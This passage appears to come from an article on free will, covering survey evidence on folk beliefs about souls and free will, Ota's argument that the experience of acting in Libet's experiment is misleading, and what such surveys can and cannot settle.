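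It is less clear whether people think free will depends on a soul. In the American sample, 77 per cent agreed that people would lack free will if they turned out to have no non-physical souls. Nahmias and Thompson report only 30 per cent agreement with the same statement among 330 people. Both groups of researchers tried to match their samples to the US population, so the gap is hard to explain, and neither figure is safe to rely on alone.

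In *The Association Between Believing in Free Will and Subjective Well-Being*, when participants defined free will in their own words, 64 per cent mentioned making choices, 50 per cent doing what one wants and 69 per cent acting without constraints. None relied on indeterminism or "magical causation". People may agree with a researcher's statement about souls without having thought of free will in those terms.

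### The experience of starting an action

Ota argues that the order of events in Libet's experiment makes the experience of acting misleading. The argument starts from the difference between how it feels to raise an arm and how it feels to have someone else lift it. Ota describes one part of the experience of acting as a sense that the action is created within consciousness.

Ota extends the argument to serious decisions. In an example from the philosopher Robert Kane, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault and must choose between getting help and going on. Ota thinks she would also experience her choice as created within consciousness, so her experience would be mistaken in the same way. But the same experience can have different causes, as when one person sees a lake and another sees a mirage that looks just like it. The businesswoman's choice may therefore not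 have the same kind of cause as a wrist movement, even if it feels like one.

The philosopher Terence Horgan agrees that people experience themselves as the source of their actions. But according to Ota, Horgan thinks this experience doesn't indicate what caused the action, so earlier brain activity does not make it mistaken. Other philosophers, including Dennett, think that people who don't feel any cause of a decision may wrongly report that they felt it had no cause.

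Ota replies that people don't feel the causes of a headache either, but aren't inclined to report that the headache felt uncaused. He asks why people would confuse not feeling a cause with feeling that there is no cause when they describe their actions, but not when they describe headaches.

People sometimes say that a headache came out of nowhere, though. They mean that they noticed nothing leading up to it, and they wouldn't be surprised to learn that dehydration had caused it. Libet's students used the same phrase about their urges, and Ota relies on it as evidence that they experienced the source of the action as lying within themselves. But the students may have meant only that they noticed nothing leading up to the urge. The phrase is also an odd way to describe something one has created, since it suggests that the urge arrived by itself.

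Ota accepts that researchers have not systematically asked participants in Libet-style experiments what acting felt like. He cites a 2013 study by Deery, Bedke and Nichols, whose participants felt able to do otherwise and described their experience of choosing in a way that conflicts with determinism. Ota's argument requires that actions seem to begin within consciousness, but the researchers did not ask participants about this. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?*, a 2026 review, notes that experiments on how deliberation feels and how this relates to free will are still relatively rare.

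### What surveys can settle

Surveys can show who holds the assumption that the timing argument relies on. If most people thought that a free decision had to come before the brain activity behind it, Libet's result would conflict with their idea of free will, even if it didn't trouble many philosophers. The responses to Jill's story suggest that many people don't think this, though Rose and colleagues give good reasons not to take the 91 per cent at face value. Deutschländer's results suggest that people associate freedom with a conscious want that comes before the *movement*, and Libet's students reported such a want.

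None of these surveys simply asked people whether they expect a conscious decision or the related brain activity to come first. Nahmias proposes showing people an imaginary news report in which scanners detect brain activity before people make decisions. Their reactions would show whether the finding troubled them, but researchers would have to ask beforehand which they expected to come first.

Surveys can't show whether a common assumption is true or even coherent. Levy points out that even people with scientific training have some inaccurate intuitions about physics. In Wisniewski and colleagues' American sample, 86 per cent of those who accepted a definition of free will that is compatible with determinism also accepted one that is not. A conscious decision could not begin before the brain activity it consists in, even if most people said it did.
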